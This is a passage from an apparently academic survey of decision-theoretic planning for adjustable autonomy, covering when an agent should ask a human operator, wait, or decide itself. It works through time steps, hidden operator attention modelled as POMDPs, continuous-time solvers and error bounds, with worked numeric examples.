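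*About Time* (2025) studies tasks whose rewards depend on clocks. In one of its examples, an agent gets more reward by waiting a tenth of a time unit than it could with whole-unit delays. But the paper also proves that an optimal policy may not exist when delays can take any real value. In a handover, for example, if the agent must decide strictly before a deadline, it can improve any plan by waiting slightly longer, so no plan is best. A discrete model always has a best plan, and with short steps the designer loses little by using it.

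#### Why general error bounds are weaker

The loss is quadratic in problems like this one, where the only error is in the timing of a switch and the designer has calculated the slice probabilities exactly. In many control problems, the designer also approximates how the state moves during each step. This approximation typically adds an error proportional to $h^2$ in every step, and since the number of steps is proportional to $1/h$, the total is proportional to $h$. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives a first-order error bound of this kind, which halves when the step is halved, for dynamics and rewards that change smoothly enough.

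The gap between a discrete plan and the continuous optimum can be harder to bound when noise disturbs the state continuously. Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization error from regularized Reinforcement Learning to continuous-time stochastic control*, bound the loss from using the discrete problem's best policy in continuous time. For a version of the problem that rewards the agent for randomising its actions, their bound is proportional to $h|\ln h|$, which is nearly linear in the step length $h$. Earlier results they cite for related problems gave errors of order $h^{1/4}$, so halving the guaranteed error required steps 16 times shorter.

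The constant in the improved bound grows as the reward for randomising shrinks. For the original problem, which has no such reward, the theorem guarantees roughly $\sqrt h$ at best, with a single control variable. The proof also assumes an unlimited horizon and no sudden jumps in the state. A handover before a deadline has a limited horizon, and the operator's answer is a sudden jump, so the theorem does not cover it and a designer has to test the time step directly.

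### Testing a step by halving it

The usual test of a step $h$ is to solve the MDP with $h$ and again with $h/2$, then run both policies in the same accurate model, such as a much finer MDP or a simulation. If the shorter step improves the result by more than a small tolerance, the designer halves it again. The comparison needs a common model because each MDP's estimate of its policy's value may contain an error in the wait cost, as in the one-minute example above.

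Halving the time step is convenient because the finer model keeps all the old decision times and adds new ones between them, so the best value cannot fall if the probabilities and costs are exact. *Markov control of continuous time Markov processes with long run functionals* (2025) uses the same kind of sequence, with steps of $2^{-m}$, to approximate processes that an agent controls for long-run average reward.

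The test can still pass by luck. In the running example, shortening the step from 5 minutes to 2.5 and then to 1.25 does not change the result, because the best allowed take-back time remains 5 minutes. That does little harm here, but the test does not cover requests that arrive at another point in the slice. If all the allowed times shift by half a step, an agent with five-minute steps can take control back after 2.5 or 7.5 minutes, and its expected utility falls from 5.85 to 5.51. With one-minute steps, a half-step shift changes the expected utility by only 0.01.

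The acceptable loss from using fixed time steps depends on how accurate the inputs are. In the running example, the agent loses about 0.42 by planning with half the true response rate, so there is little reason to use steps much shorter than a minute until the designer has better estimates. With the hard deadline, though, one-minute steps can cause almost as large a loss, so shorter or better-placed steps are worthwhile.

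### Using fewer steps and states

If a uniform step that passes the test makes the model too large, the designer can use uneven steps. The agent in the running example gains nothing from choosing every 30 seconds during the first two minutes, when it should clearly wait. With eight decision times, at 0, 2, 4, 4.5, 5, 6, 8 and 12 minutes, it loses only 0.001, as much as with a half-minute grid of 25 decision times over the same period. The designer needs to know roughly when the switch occurs, and can find out by solving a coarse model first and adding decision times around its switching points. In a model with several meetings or operators, the switches may occur at many different times, so uneven steps remove fewer decision times.

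Recent work in robotics uses uneven steps for similar reasons. In *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025), a planner steering a vehicle through a maze chooses among several step lengths, taking long steps where it can and short ones for tight turns or corrections. In *TARC* (2025), a robot's learned policy chooses both an action and how long to hold it. The training method discounts later rewards by elapsed time, as in a semi-MDP. A handover policy could likewise choose "ask, and look again in two minutes", although neither paper tests a planner that waits for people.

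Backward induction computes a value for every state, including those the agent will never reach. Heuristic search can skip such states by starting from the current state and exploring the most promising continuations first, using an optimistic estimate of what each can still achieve. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) extends a search method that replaces time steps with intervals during which a state or an action is either safe or unsafe. Earlier versions planned for one known start time, while the new method plans for all start times at once, so the agent can settle on its start time later. This could suit operators with known working hours. However, only the start time is unknown in this kind of planning, and a handover planner also has to deal with random response times.

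Electric Elves also let users remove states by forbidding actions or situations. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, or from acting alone when they were in the office at the time of a meeting. Before calculating values, the planner marked each forbidden state and worked backward, ruling out every action that might lead to one. Users could require actions or states too, but if a requirement conflicted with a prohibition, the prohibition took priority.

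In one experiment, Scerri and colleagues combined ten such constraints from all the users. No single user was able or willing to supply all ten. The constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%, and by 53% in the version with 4,400 states. But the users had introduced them to control Friday's behaviour, and a constraint that excludes the best strategy lowers the expected utility.

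Sometimes a system no longer needs an MDP once the designer knows the best strategy. The presenter auctions had similar costs and bidding patterns, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the auction MDP with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then decided at a calculated time. They checked the new code against the records of three auctions, which the MDP had closed with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining. The new code would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining. The MDP responded more closely to incoming bids, but the differences were a few hours at most in auctions that could last for days.

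### Handovers that take several steps

So far, an operator has been able to decide as soon as an answer comes, but a person who takes over a moving robot first has to turn to the screen and understand the situation. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues (2010) include this delay in what they call a mixed MDP. Its state combines the robot's condition with the operator's level of attention, from 0 to $n$. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and the operator can steer only at the highest level, but control can return to the robot at any time.

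The mixed MDP combines two ordinary MDPs, one for the robot acting alone and one for the operator steering it. They share states and goals but differ in actions and transition probabilities. In each step, the plan specifies who is in control, what they should do, and whether to ask the operator for more or less attention. Attention carries a penalty, and changes in attention level are probabilistic because the operator may ignore a request or be too busy to comply. A standard MDP algorithm can solve the combined problem.

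Because attention builds up gradually, the robot has to ask before it needs help. Suppose the operator's attention must rise by three levels, and at each step a request raises it by one level with probability 0.5. The handover then takes six steps on average. If the robot asks six steps before it reaches difficult ground, there is a 34% chance that the operator will not be ready in time. If it asks ten steps before, the chance falls to about 5%, but the operator is likely to spend longer watching a robot that does not yet need help.

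Mouaddib and colleagues illustrated the model with a robot that had to photograph three places on a 7 by 7 grid, where some cells were hard to cross without help. With four attention levels, the robot's position and the operator's attention give 196 states, and tracking which photographs the robot has taken raises the total to 1,568. Four attention levels add far fewer states than an elapsed time with 200 possible values would. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot, which drove itself through open areas and asked for help in cluttered ones. They gave no measurements of how much the operator's help improved the robot's performance or how much attention that help required.

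*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) uses two time scales to plan for a car that can drive itself only on some roads, because the journey is long and each handover is short. The route planner works from one intersection to the next, and its state records the car's position and who is driving. A separate model plans each handover second by second, and its state includes the time remaining. It chooses which messages to send the driver, balancing the need for a response against the annoyance of repeated warnings. It can also end the attempt and have the car pull over.

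The solved handover model supplies the probability that a transfer will succeed, and the route planner uses that probability when it considers a road on which the car cannot drive itself. Separating the two models avoids much unnecessary detail. A single model of an hour's drive in one-second steps would need 3,600 time slices for every combination of road and driver. A handover model that allows at most one minute needs 60, and the route planner needs no clock. This approach depends on the handover model's estimate of whether the driver is paying attention. The car's sensors leave this uncertain, so Wray and colleagues model the handover as a POMDP.

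## Planning when the operator's state is hidden

An agent often cannot tell whether its operator is watching the screen, overloaded with other work or away from the desk. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reviews two systems that plan for this. In the first, volunteers identified targets for a team of automated agents while memorising strings of digits, and an eye tracker showed which part of the screen they were looking at. In the second, a robot's operator might have "attentional tunnelling", which means concentrating so hard on one task that they miss changes elsewhere. A classifier estimated this from eye movements and heart activity, but was sometimes wrong.

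An ordinary MDP is enough, and a POMDP unnecessary, if the operator's silence is the only evidence of their state. The time since the request can then stand in for the belief, as the count of failed searches does in Wang and colleagues' model. But when readings from an eye tracker may suggest different states, the agent's belief at a given time depends on which readings it has received, and the best action may depend on them too.

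### Plans as straight lines

Suppose the operator is either attentive or away, and the agent believes with probability $p$ that the operator is attentive. As in the running example, the operator's answer is worth 10 and the agent's own decision is worth 4. If the operator is attentive, waiting for the answer reduces its value by 1, which leaves 9. If the operator is away, the agent loses 3 by waiting and then decides for itself, which leaves 1. Asking is therefore worth $9p+1(1-p)=1+8p$, while deciding immediately is worth 4 whatever $p$ is. The agent should ask if $p$ is above 0.375.

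The agent could also check an eye tracker first. Suppose its reading is correct with probability 0.85 and checking it reduces the reward by 0.3. The agent then asks the operator when the reading is "attentive" and decides for itself when it is "away". This plan is worth $0.85\times9+0.15\times4-0.3=7.95$ if the operator is attentive and $0.15\times1+0.85\times4-0.3=3.25$ if not, so its expected value is $3.25+4.7p$. It is the best of the three plans when $p$ is between about 0.16 and 0.68.

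If $p$ is 0.3 and the operator's state does not change during the check, Bayes' rule raises $p$ to 0.71 after a reading of "attentive" and lowers it to 0.07 after a reading of "away".

Each plan's value is a straight line in $p$. With more than two hidden states, it is a linear function of the whole belief $b$, and researchers call the list of its values in each state an α-vector. As Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) explain in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, the best value with $n$ steps left is the highest of a finite set $\Gamma_n$ of such functions:

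$$V_n(b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma_n}\sum_s \alpha(s)\,b(s)$$

### How the number of plans grows

An exact solver builds this set backward from the deadline. A plan with $t$ steps left consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, one of the plans with $t-1$ steps left. In the worst case, the number of plans is therefore

$$N(t)=|A|\,N(t-1)^{|\Omega|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|\Omega|$ is the number of observations. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four.

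Most of these plans are not best for any belief. In the example above, asking and deciding both end the process, so there are 11 two-step plans rather than 27, and only three are best for at least one belief. A solver can prune (discard) the others without changing the value, but it has to generate the plans before it can identify which to prune, usually by solving many linear programs. Lauri and colleagues recommend exact solvers only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

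Shorter time steps make this much worse. Halving the step turns a four-step problem into an eight-step one and raises the worst case from about 14 million plans to $3^{255}$, or roughly $5\times10^{121}$. For an MDP with the same states, halving the step only doubles the computation for backward induction, as long as each action takes one step.

Shorter steps also make each observation less informative. In the earlier example of an attentive or distracted user, one silent minute lowered the probability that the user was attentive from 0.5 to 0.39. A silent half-minute lowers it only to 0.44, so the planner has to branch twice to gain the same information. If a sensor reports at irregular times, the designer also has to add artificial "no reading" observations for the steps in between. *POMDPs in Continuous Time and Discrete Spaces* (Alt, Schultheis and Koeppl, 2020) raises this difficulty.

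### Ruling out beliefs the agent cannot reach

*Exploiting Belief Bounds* (Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe, 2005) speeds up POMDP planning for personal assistants that reschedule meetings and allocate tasks. Varakantham's thesis, *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains* (2007), describes the task allocation problem. A group must finish linked tasks, such as the parts of a research paper, before a deadline. At each step, an agent can wait, ask its user about progress, or give the task to someone else. Asking disturbs the user, who may not reply, but a reply reveals the exact progress. Without one, the agent sees only a rough indication of progress, and it may not know whether anyone else is free to take over.

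Planning ahead matters because some people do most of their work well before the deadline and others just before it. An agent that looked only at present progress might take a task away from someone who would have finished on time.

A small version of the problem, with five levels of progress and five decision points, has 25 states. Because the clock always moves forward by one step, only five of these states are possible at any decision point, and limits on how fast people work may rule out more. An ordinary exact solver would still compute plans for beliefs spread over all 25. The method of Varakantham and colleagues calculates which beliefs the agent could hold at each step and discards plans that are best only for other beliefs.

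In the eye-tracker example, suppose that before each reading an attentive operator leaves with probability 0.1 and an absent one returns with probability 0.3. Whatever the agent believed earlier, $p$ is then between 0.3 and 0.9 just before the reading. It is between 0.71 and 0.98 after a reading of "attentive" and between 0.07 and 0.61 after a reading of "away". If the agent must then ask or decide, asking is better whenever $p$ is above 0.375. The planner can therefore drop "decide" from the branch for "attentive" and keep both options for "away". This leaves two combined plans instead of four, and the saving multiplies with each further step.

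With many states, the updated probability of a state is a ratio of two linear functions of the old belief. Varakantham's method finds the highest possible value of this ratio using Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Varakantham and colleagues added their bounds to two of the fastest exact solvers of the time and reported speedups of about tenfold. The policy remains optimal for every belief the agent can reach. But the speedup is small compared with the growth in the number of plans, which the fourth step alone multiplied by 6,561 in the worst case above. Two years later, Varakantham still described long run times as a significant obstacle to using POMDPs in personal assistants. The bounds also help less when the operator's state can change quickly, because the agent can then reach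 a wider range of beliefs.

In a 2007 follow-up, *Towards Efficient Computation of Quality Bounded Solutions in POMDPs*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues combined belief bounds with approximation. Their solver keeps only enough plans to stay within a chosen distance of the best value, so the designer decides in advance how much utility to give up for speed.

### Planning for a sample of beliefs

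Point-based solvers avoid the worst case by choosing a limited set of beliefs and keeping one α-vector for each. With 500 beliefs, they store at most 500 plans, however many steps remain. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* presents the approach as a remedy for the "curse of history", the growth in the number of plans as the planner looks further ahead. The solver concentrates on beliefs that the agent is likely to reach, and can add more as it runs. By 2010, the fastest point-based solvers took seconds on problems with hundreds of states and could handle some with up to 100,000 states.

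The price is a weaker guarantee. For one widely used solver, point-based value iteration, Varakantham gives the error bound

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\varepsilon_b}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, and $\varepsilon_b$ is the largest distance between any belief and the nearest one in the sample. If $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$ is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and $\varepsilon_b$ is 0.1, the bound is 400. The best and worst possible policies differ by at most 200, so the bound gives no useful information. It also becomes infinite when $\gamma$ is 1, the natural choice for a task with a short deadline. The policy may still be very good, but the designer has to run simulations to find out.

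Covering the beliefs densely is practical only if there are few hidden states. If probabilities are restricted to multiples of 0.05, there are 21 possible beliefs over two hidden states and about 10 million over ten. Much of the state is visible during a handover, since the agent knows the time, who has control and whether anyone has answered. Both systems described by Chanel and colleagues use a mixed-observability MDP, in which the belief covers only the hidden part of the state. For example, the robot's mode and mission stage are visible, while the operator's availability is hidden.

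The 20-second handover in the previous section had 1,400 states for control and the clock. If the operator can also be attentive or away, the planner can store a value for each of 21 beliefs, or probabilities that the operator is attentive, in every state. This takes 29,400 entries, far fewer than the 140,700 states needed to track one elapsed time. The planner can interpolate between neighbouring beliefs. The value as a function of belief is the maximum of several straight lines, so interpolation never underestimates it, and the result is an upper limit on what any policy could achieve.

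*Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) reduces the hidden part of the operator's state in another way. The robot decides when to take control from a remote operator and when to give it back. In principle, it should consider the operator's beliefs, including those about the robot, but this takes a great deal of computation. The robot can observe the operator's commands because they pass through it, so Jiang and Odom use them in place of the beliefs. For example, the robot can take over a search when the operator has spent too long in one area.

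#### Planning during the task

Online solvers plan from the current belief, take one action, observe the result and plan again, rather than preparing a policy for every belief. With three actions and two observations, looking eight steps ahead from a single belief gives $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, possible sequences, which is far smaller than the worst case for an exact solver. Sampling solvers such as POMCP and DESPOT examine only some of these sequences. They draw possible hidden states from the belief, simulate what might follow and devote most of their computation to promising actions.

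These solvers can handle very large state spaces because they need only a simulator of the problem. But the agent needs time to compute as the deadline approaches, and a limited number of simulations can miss rare events. If one request in a thousand leads to a disaster, there is a 61% chance that 500 simulated requests will include no disasters. More simulations reduce this risk, and some recent methods give a firm bound on the loss from an online plan, but sampling alone does not provide a guarantee for every belief before the system starts.

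### Hidden states in continuous time

A model in continuous time does not need artificial observations or a fixed step. In the model of Alt and colleagues, the hidden state changes after exponential waiting times, as in a CTMDP, and noisy observations arrive at random moments. Let $\Lambda(s',s\mid a)$ be the rate of moving from $s'$ to $s$ under action $a$, with $\Lambda(s,s\mid a)$ equal to minus the total rate of leaving $s$. Between observations, the belief changes smoothly:

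$$\frac{db(s)}{dt}=\sum_{s'}\Lambda(s',s\mid a)\,b(s')$$

When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule moves the belief at once to a new value.

If an attentive operator leaves at a rate of 0.1 per minute and an absent one returns at 0.3 per minute, the equation becomes $dp/dt=0.3(1-p)-0.1p$. Without new evidence, $p$ approaches 0.75. If a reading has just lowered $p$ to 0.15, it passes 0.375 after about 1.2 minutes. Assuming the same payoffs as before and no further readings, the agent should make new decisions alone until then and ask the operator afterward.

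The value of a belief satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation:

$$V(b)=\max_a\Big\{\sum_s R(s,a)\,b(s)+\tau\sum_s\frac{\partial V}{\partial b(s)}\frac{db(s)}{dt}+\tau\lambda\big(E[V(b^+)]-V(b)\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the reward the agent expects to be earning now, and the second is the change in value as the belief drifts. The third is the expected gain from an observation, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which observations arrive and $b^+$ is the belief after an observation. The constant $\tau$ sets how far ahead the agent looks. Alt and colleagues assume that the task has no end, so a handover with a deadline would need the remaining time as an additional variable.

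This equation has no general closed-form solution. Alt and colleagues trained neural networks to satisfy it approximately, either at randomly chosen beliefs or at beliefs that arose in simulated runs. They tested this on a problem with two hidden states, a navigation problem on a 6 by 6 grid, and a network-traffic problem with 30 states. The policies looked sensible, but the evaluation was qualitative and did not measure how far they were from optimal. They also found that training converged slowly when there were many states.

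In *Approximate Control for Continuous-Time POMDPs*, Eich, Alt and Koeppl (2024) controlled a far larger system of three queues, each holding up to 1,000 packets, with about a billion states in total. They described each queue by a binomial distribution with one adjustable number instead of storing a probability for every state. This approximation tracked the average queue lengths well but their spread poorly. It also treated the queues as independent, so the agent could not use a measurement of one queue to update its estimates of the others.

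They chose actions with a shortcut called QMDP, which first solves the problem as if the state were visible, then averages each action's value over the current belief. In effect, it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it gives actions no credit for the information they provide. Suppose the agent in the eye-tracker example can also wait, with a penalty of 0.2. With $p$ at 0.5, QMDP assigns a value of 6.3 to waiting, 6.2 to checking the tracker and 5 to asking. The agent therefore waits, learns nothing and faces the same choice again, possibly until the deadline. QMDP suits problems in which evidence arrives whatever the agent does, but not those in which the agent must decide whether to seek it.

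Eich and colleagues knew of no other method for continuous-time POMDPs with large discrete state spaces, so they had nothing to compare theirs with. Their second observation model could be useful for handovers. In it, the agent sees some parts of the state exactly and updates its belief about the rest even while those parts stay unchanged. One such visible part is whether the operator has answered, so continued silence would count as evidence about the operator's hidden state. In the model of Alt and colleagues, observations arrive at a rate that does not depend on the hidden state, so a gap between them gives no information about that state.

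### Testing whether the hidden state matters

Before building a POMDP, a designer can calculate how much better the agent would do if it always knew the hidden state. No sensor or solver can improve the agent's performance by more than this. The table shows this calculation for the eye-tracker example.

| Probability that the operator is attentive | Decide now | Ask now | Check the tracker first | State known for free |
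|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.80 | 3.72 | 4.50 |
| 0.3 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 4.66 | 5.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.60 | 6.50 |
| 0.7 | 4.00 | 6.60 | 6.54 | 7.50 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 8.20 | 7.48 | 8.50 |

If the operator is attentive 90% of the time and the agent has no other evidence, the agent should ask without checking first, because even perfect knowledge of the operator's state would add only 0.3, which equals the penalty for a check. If the probability that the operator is attentive is 0.3 for half of all decisions and 0.9 for the rest, checking adds 0.66 per decision in the first group and nothing in the second, or 0.33 per decision on average. The designer can weigh that gain against the extra planning and the cost of the sensor.

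The tracker also has to be accurate enough. With $p$ at 0.5, checking first is better than asking without checking only if the tracker is right more than 70% of the time. At 65%, the plan that relies on it is worth 4.8, while asking without checking is worth 5. Chanel and colleagues warn that measurements of mental state vary with the operator, the task and the session, so accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to daily use.

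If the possible gain is large enough, the designer should next run the MDP and POMDP policies in the same simulation, with the operator's state hidden from both. The designer should compare the utility the policies achieve as well as how often their actions differ, since different actions may have nearly the same utility.

The comparison also depends on what the reward includes. In the search-and-rescue experiment, volunteers did better on the digit task when the planner used the eye tracker, but the mission reward was about the same with and without it. The reward left out the digit task, so the improvement was a side effect of sending volunteers fewer requests when they seemed busy. The planner also relied on invented figures for how accurately people and machines identified targets. A designer who wants to protect the operator's time has to include a penalty for interruptions in the reward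 before testing whether a POMDP is worth using.

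## Solving with a continuous clock

A fixed-step planner stores one number for each state at each time point. Often these numbers stay constant over long stretches or follow a straight line. The planner can then store a function of time for each discrete state, as a short list of line segments and their start times. Boyan and Littman's TMDP solver uses this representation.

### The value equations of a TMDP

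An action in a TMDP can have several outcomes. Each outcome $\mu$ leads to a state $x'_\mu$ after a random duration $\delta$ with density $P_\mu$. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$ at time $t$, outcome $\mu$ occurs with probability $L(\mu\mid x,t,a)$ and brings a reward $R(\mu,t,\delta)$. The best value then satisfies

$$V(x,t)=\sup_{t'\ge t}\Big(\int_t^{t'}K(x,s)\,ds+\max_a Q(x,t',a)\Big)$$

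$$Q(x,t,a)=\sum_\mu L(\mu\mid x,t,a)\,U(\mu,t)$$

$$U(\mu,t)=\int P_\mu(\delta)\,\big[R(\mu,t,\delta)+V(x'_\mu,t+\delta)\big]\,d\delta$$

The third equation gives the value of an outcome, the second averages over outcomes, and the first maximizes over actions and start times. $K$ is the reward per unit of time for staying in a state before acting, which Boyan and Littman call "dawdling". For example, a commuter can dawdle at home until the rush hour ends. For some outcomes, such as catching a train, $P_\mu$ describes the clock time of arrival instead of the duration, because boarding earlier does not make the train arrive sooner.

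In a handover, "ask the operator" is an action whose duration $\delta$ is the response time. The reward includes the quality of the answer minus the wait cost $W(t+\delta)-W(t)$. Solving the equations gives the value of asking at every moment, without a separate calculation for each time slice.

### Inputs that keep the functions piecewise linear

In general these value functions can take any shape, and a computer cannot store them exactly. Boyan and Littman therefore restrict the inputs so that every value function is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight segments that meet at breakpoints:

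- The reward must be a sum of piecewise linear functions of the start time, the arrival time and the duration.
- The outcome probabilities $L$ and the dawdling rate $K$ must be piecewise constant in time. A sloping probability multiplied by a sloping value would give a curve.
- Each duration or arrival time must come from a finite list of possible values.

The third restriction matters most for handovers. With a finite list of durations, the value of an action is a weighted average of shifted copies of the next state's value function, so it stays piecewise linear. If the duration were uniformly distributed between two and four minutes, the result would contain quadratic pieces. The next round of calculation would produce cubic pieces, and the degree would keep rising.

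The running example breaks two of these rules. Its wait cost, $e^{0.3t}-1$, is a curve, but straight lines between whole minutes stay within 0.05 of it for the first five minutes. On these lines, the cost rises by 1.16 in the fifth minute and 1.57 in the sixth. The rise first exceeds the take-back rule's threshold of 1.2 in the sixth minute, so the take-back time moves from 4.62 minutes to 5, which loses only about 0.01.

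Replacing the exponential response time is harder. If the model only allows answers after exactly 2, 5 or 10 minutes, the planner will schedule taking back control just after one of those times, because waiting between them adds delay with no chance of an answer. The list of durations then limits when the planner acts, much as a time step would.

The 8 o'clock train problem shows how the solver builds the functions. The value of arriving at work is 1 before 11:00, then falls linearly to 0 at noon. The back road from the end of the highway takes exactly an hour, so the value function at the end of the highway is the same but shifted one hour earlier. At home, the commuter can drive or try to catch the train. The value of trying is constant until 7:50. A commuter who tries after 7:50 is back home 15 minutes later, so the value of trying is then the home value shifted 15 minutes earlier. Because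 the value at home appears on both sides of the equation, the solver has to update the functions repeatedly until they stop changing.

### From crossing curves to a handover time

Taking the maximum over actions also adds breakpoints. In an example with invented numbers, a decision keeps its full value until minute 10, then declines linearly to zero at minute 20. The operator's decision is worth 10 at full value and the agent's is worth 4. The agent can decide instantly, while the operator answers after either 2 or 9 minutes with equal probability.

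| Minute | Value of asking now | Value of deciding now | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 4.00 | ask |
| 5 | 8.00 | 4.00 | ask |
| 8 | 6.50 | 4.00 | ask |
| 10 | 4.50 | 4.00 | ask |
| 10.83 | 3.67 | 3.67 | either |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.20 | decide |
| 15 | 1.50 | 2.00 | decide |

Between minutes 10 and 11, asking is worth $14.5-t$ and deciding is worth $8-0.4t$. The two values are equal at $t=6.5/0.6$, or about 10.83 minutes, which is the handover time. The agent should pass the question to the operator if it arises before then and decide alone if it arises later. Although all the inputs were in whole minutes, the handover time falls between two of them, so a planner with one-minute steps could only approximate it. In RIAACT's test problem, the better action also changes at the 3.6-second switch.

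A continuous clock is not guaranteed to need less storage than a grid, because the number of breakpoints can grow with each stage. The combined value function here has four, at minutes 1, 8, 10.83 and 20. If the agent must first find out who is on duty, which takes either one minute or three, the value of starting that search is an average of two shifted copies of the function, so four breakpoints become eight. After ten stages with two possible durations each, there can be 1,024 different total durations, each shifting the breakpoints by a different amount. A grid with one-minute steps would still have only 21 time points per state. In practice, many totals coincide, and taking the maximum removes many breakpoints, as it does here with the ones at minutes 10, 11 and 18.

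### Pieces against grid points

Boyan and Littman compared their solver with a grid fine enough to give exact values at its own time points. One test was a commute from San Francisco to NASA's Ames Research Center, with 14 states for combinations of place and traffic. The commuter aimed to arrive by 9:00, and the penalty for arriving later grew until noon and was infinite after that. There were also per-minute penalties for time in light traffic, in heavy traffic and on the train.

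In the other tests, the planner chose which target a telescope should observe next during a 13-hour night. Each target was visible only at certain times, and moving and recalibrating the telescope took random amounts of time.

| Problem | Discrete states | Linear pieces | Grid values | Seconds with pieces | Seconds with grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 14 | 651 | 5,054 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Telescope, 10 targets | 11 | 186 | 14,311 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
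| Telescope, 25 targets | 26 | 716 | 33,826 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Telescope, 50 targets | 51 | 1,252 | 66,351 | 6.3 | 34.5 |
| Telescope, 100 targets | 101 | 2,711 | 131,300 | 17.9 | 154.1 |

The run times come from a 296 MHz workstation and are now only of historical interest, but the counts do not depend on the machine. For the telescope, the piecewise solver was 4 to 13 times faster than the grid. For the commute, the grid was twice as fast, though it stored nearly eight times as many values. The grid needed one backward sweep, while the piecewise solver needed 13, and the commute had about 46 pieces per state.

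The counts also overstate the memory saving, because each piece takes about three numbers to store (a breakpoint, a slope and a height) and each grid point takes one. With 100 targets, the saving is about 16-fold rather than the 48-fold suggested by the counts. The comparison used time points 0.01 hours apart, but an observatory that could tolerate steps of 0.1 hours would need only about 13,000 grid values for 100 targets.

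### Lazy approximation

Boyan and Littman saw the finite list of durations as their method's main weakness. Five years later, *Lazy Approximation for Solving Continuous Finite-Horizon MDPs* (Li and Littman, 2005) proposed a way to avoid it. Ordinary discretisation replaces the continuous problem with a grid before solving it, whereas lazy approximation simplifies only when a calculation produces a function too complicated to carry forward.

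The method describes each duration by a piecewise constant density, like a histogram, and begins each round with piecewise constant value functions. Combining the two gives a piecewise linear function, which the solver calculates exactly. The solver then approximates that function with as few constant steps as a chosen tolerance allows and begins the next round. Without this approximation, the polynomial degree would rise in every round, as it does in Boyan and Littman's solver when durations are continuous.

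If every value going into a round is wrong by at most $e$, averages and maxima of those values are also wrong by at most $e$. The replacement in each round adds at most the tolerance $\eta$, so the total error after $n$ rounds is at most $n\eta$. This limit assumes that the histogram describes the durations correctly. A poor histogram adds an error that the tolerance does not control.

Greater accuracy requires more pieces here too. The value function in the handover example falls from 10 to 0. One constant step can cover a fall of 0.2 while staying within 0.1 of the function, so the solver needs 50 steps, although five straight lines would represent the function exactly. If the total error over five rounds must stay within 0.1, each round has a tolerance of 0.02 and the function needs 250 steps. The method saves most when the value stays constant for long periods, since each of those periods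 needs only one step.

Li and Littman report that lazy approximation performed much better than discretisation in their experiments, and they also used it to plan for a planetary rover. Other researchers kept the continuous clock but replaced the durations with phase-type distributions.

### Error bounds for exponential waiting times

For standard CTMDPs, researchers in computer verification have worked out how many time steps guarantee a given accuracy. They usually study time-bounded reachability, which is the highest probability of reaching a goal state before a deadline. In a handover, the goal state could be one in which someone has made a sound decision.

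Neuhäußer and Zhang (2009), in *Time-Bounded Reachability in Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes*, divide a deadline $z$ into $k$ equal steps and allow at most one transition per step. If $\lambda$ is the highest exit rate of any state, the fixed-step model never overestimates the true probability, and it underestimates it by at most

$$\frac{(\lambda z)^2}{2k}$$

To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the planner therefore needs $k=(\lambda z)^2/(2\varepsilon)$ steps.

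The fixed-step model goes wrong only when two or more transitions fall within one step of length $z/k$. The number of transitions in a step is at most Poisson with mean $\lambda z/k$, so the probability of two or more is at most $(\lambda z/k)^2/2$. Summing over the $k$ steps gives the bound above.

Suppose an operator must notice a request and then answer it, each stage takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one minute, and the deadline is two minutes away. Then $\lambda z=2$, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires $4/0.02=200$ steps of 0.6 seconds each. The true probability of an answer in time is $1-3e^{-2}=0.5940$, and the 200-step model gives 0.5926, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound.

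With a 20-minute deadline, the same guarantee requires 20,000 steps. The bound also uses the highest rate in the model, even if that rate belongs to a part that has little to do with the decision. If the two-minute problem also included a sensor that changes state ten times a second, $\lambda z$ would rise to 1,200 and the bound would require 72 million steps. A designer should remove such fast components, or replace them with their average effect, before using a solver of this kind.

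Neuhäußer and Zhang proved their result for models in which every action available in a state has the same exit rate. Adding self-transitions converts other models to this form if the agent may change its action while it waits, which it must do to take back control. The theorem covers only probabilities, and they left rewards to future work, so it does not directly apply to a handover whose wait cost grows over time.

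### Fewer steps for the same accuracy

High precision makes the simple method impractical. Fearnley, Rabe and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Approximation of Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Markov Games*, calculated that with a highest rate of 1, a time limit of 10 and a permitted error of $10^{-7}$, existing methods could need a billion intervals. They start from the differential equation for $f(l,t)$, the best probability of reaching the goal from state $l$ when the time is $t$:

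$$-\frac{df(l,t)}{dt}=\max_a\sum_{l'}R(l,a,l')\,\big[f(l',t)-f(l,t)\big]$$

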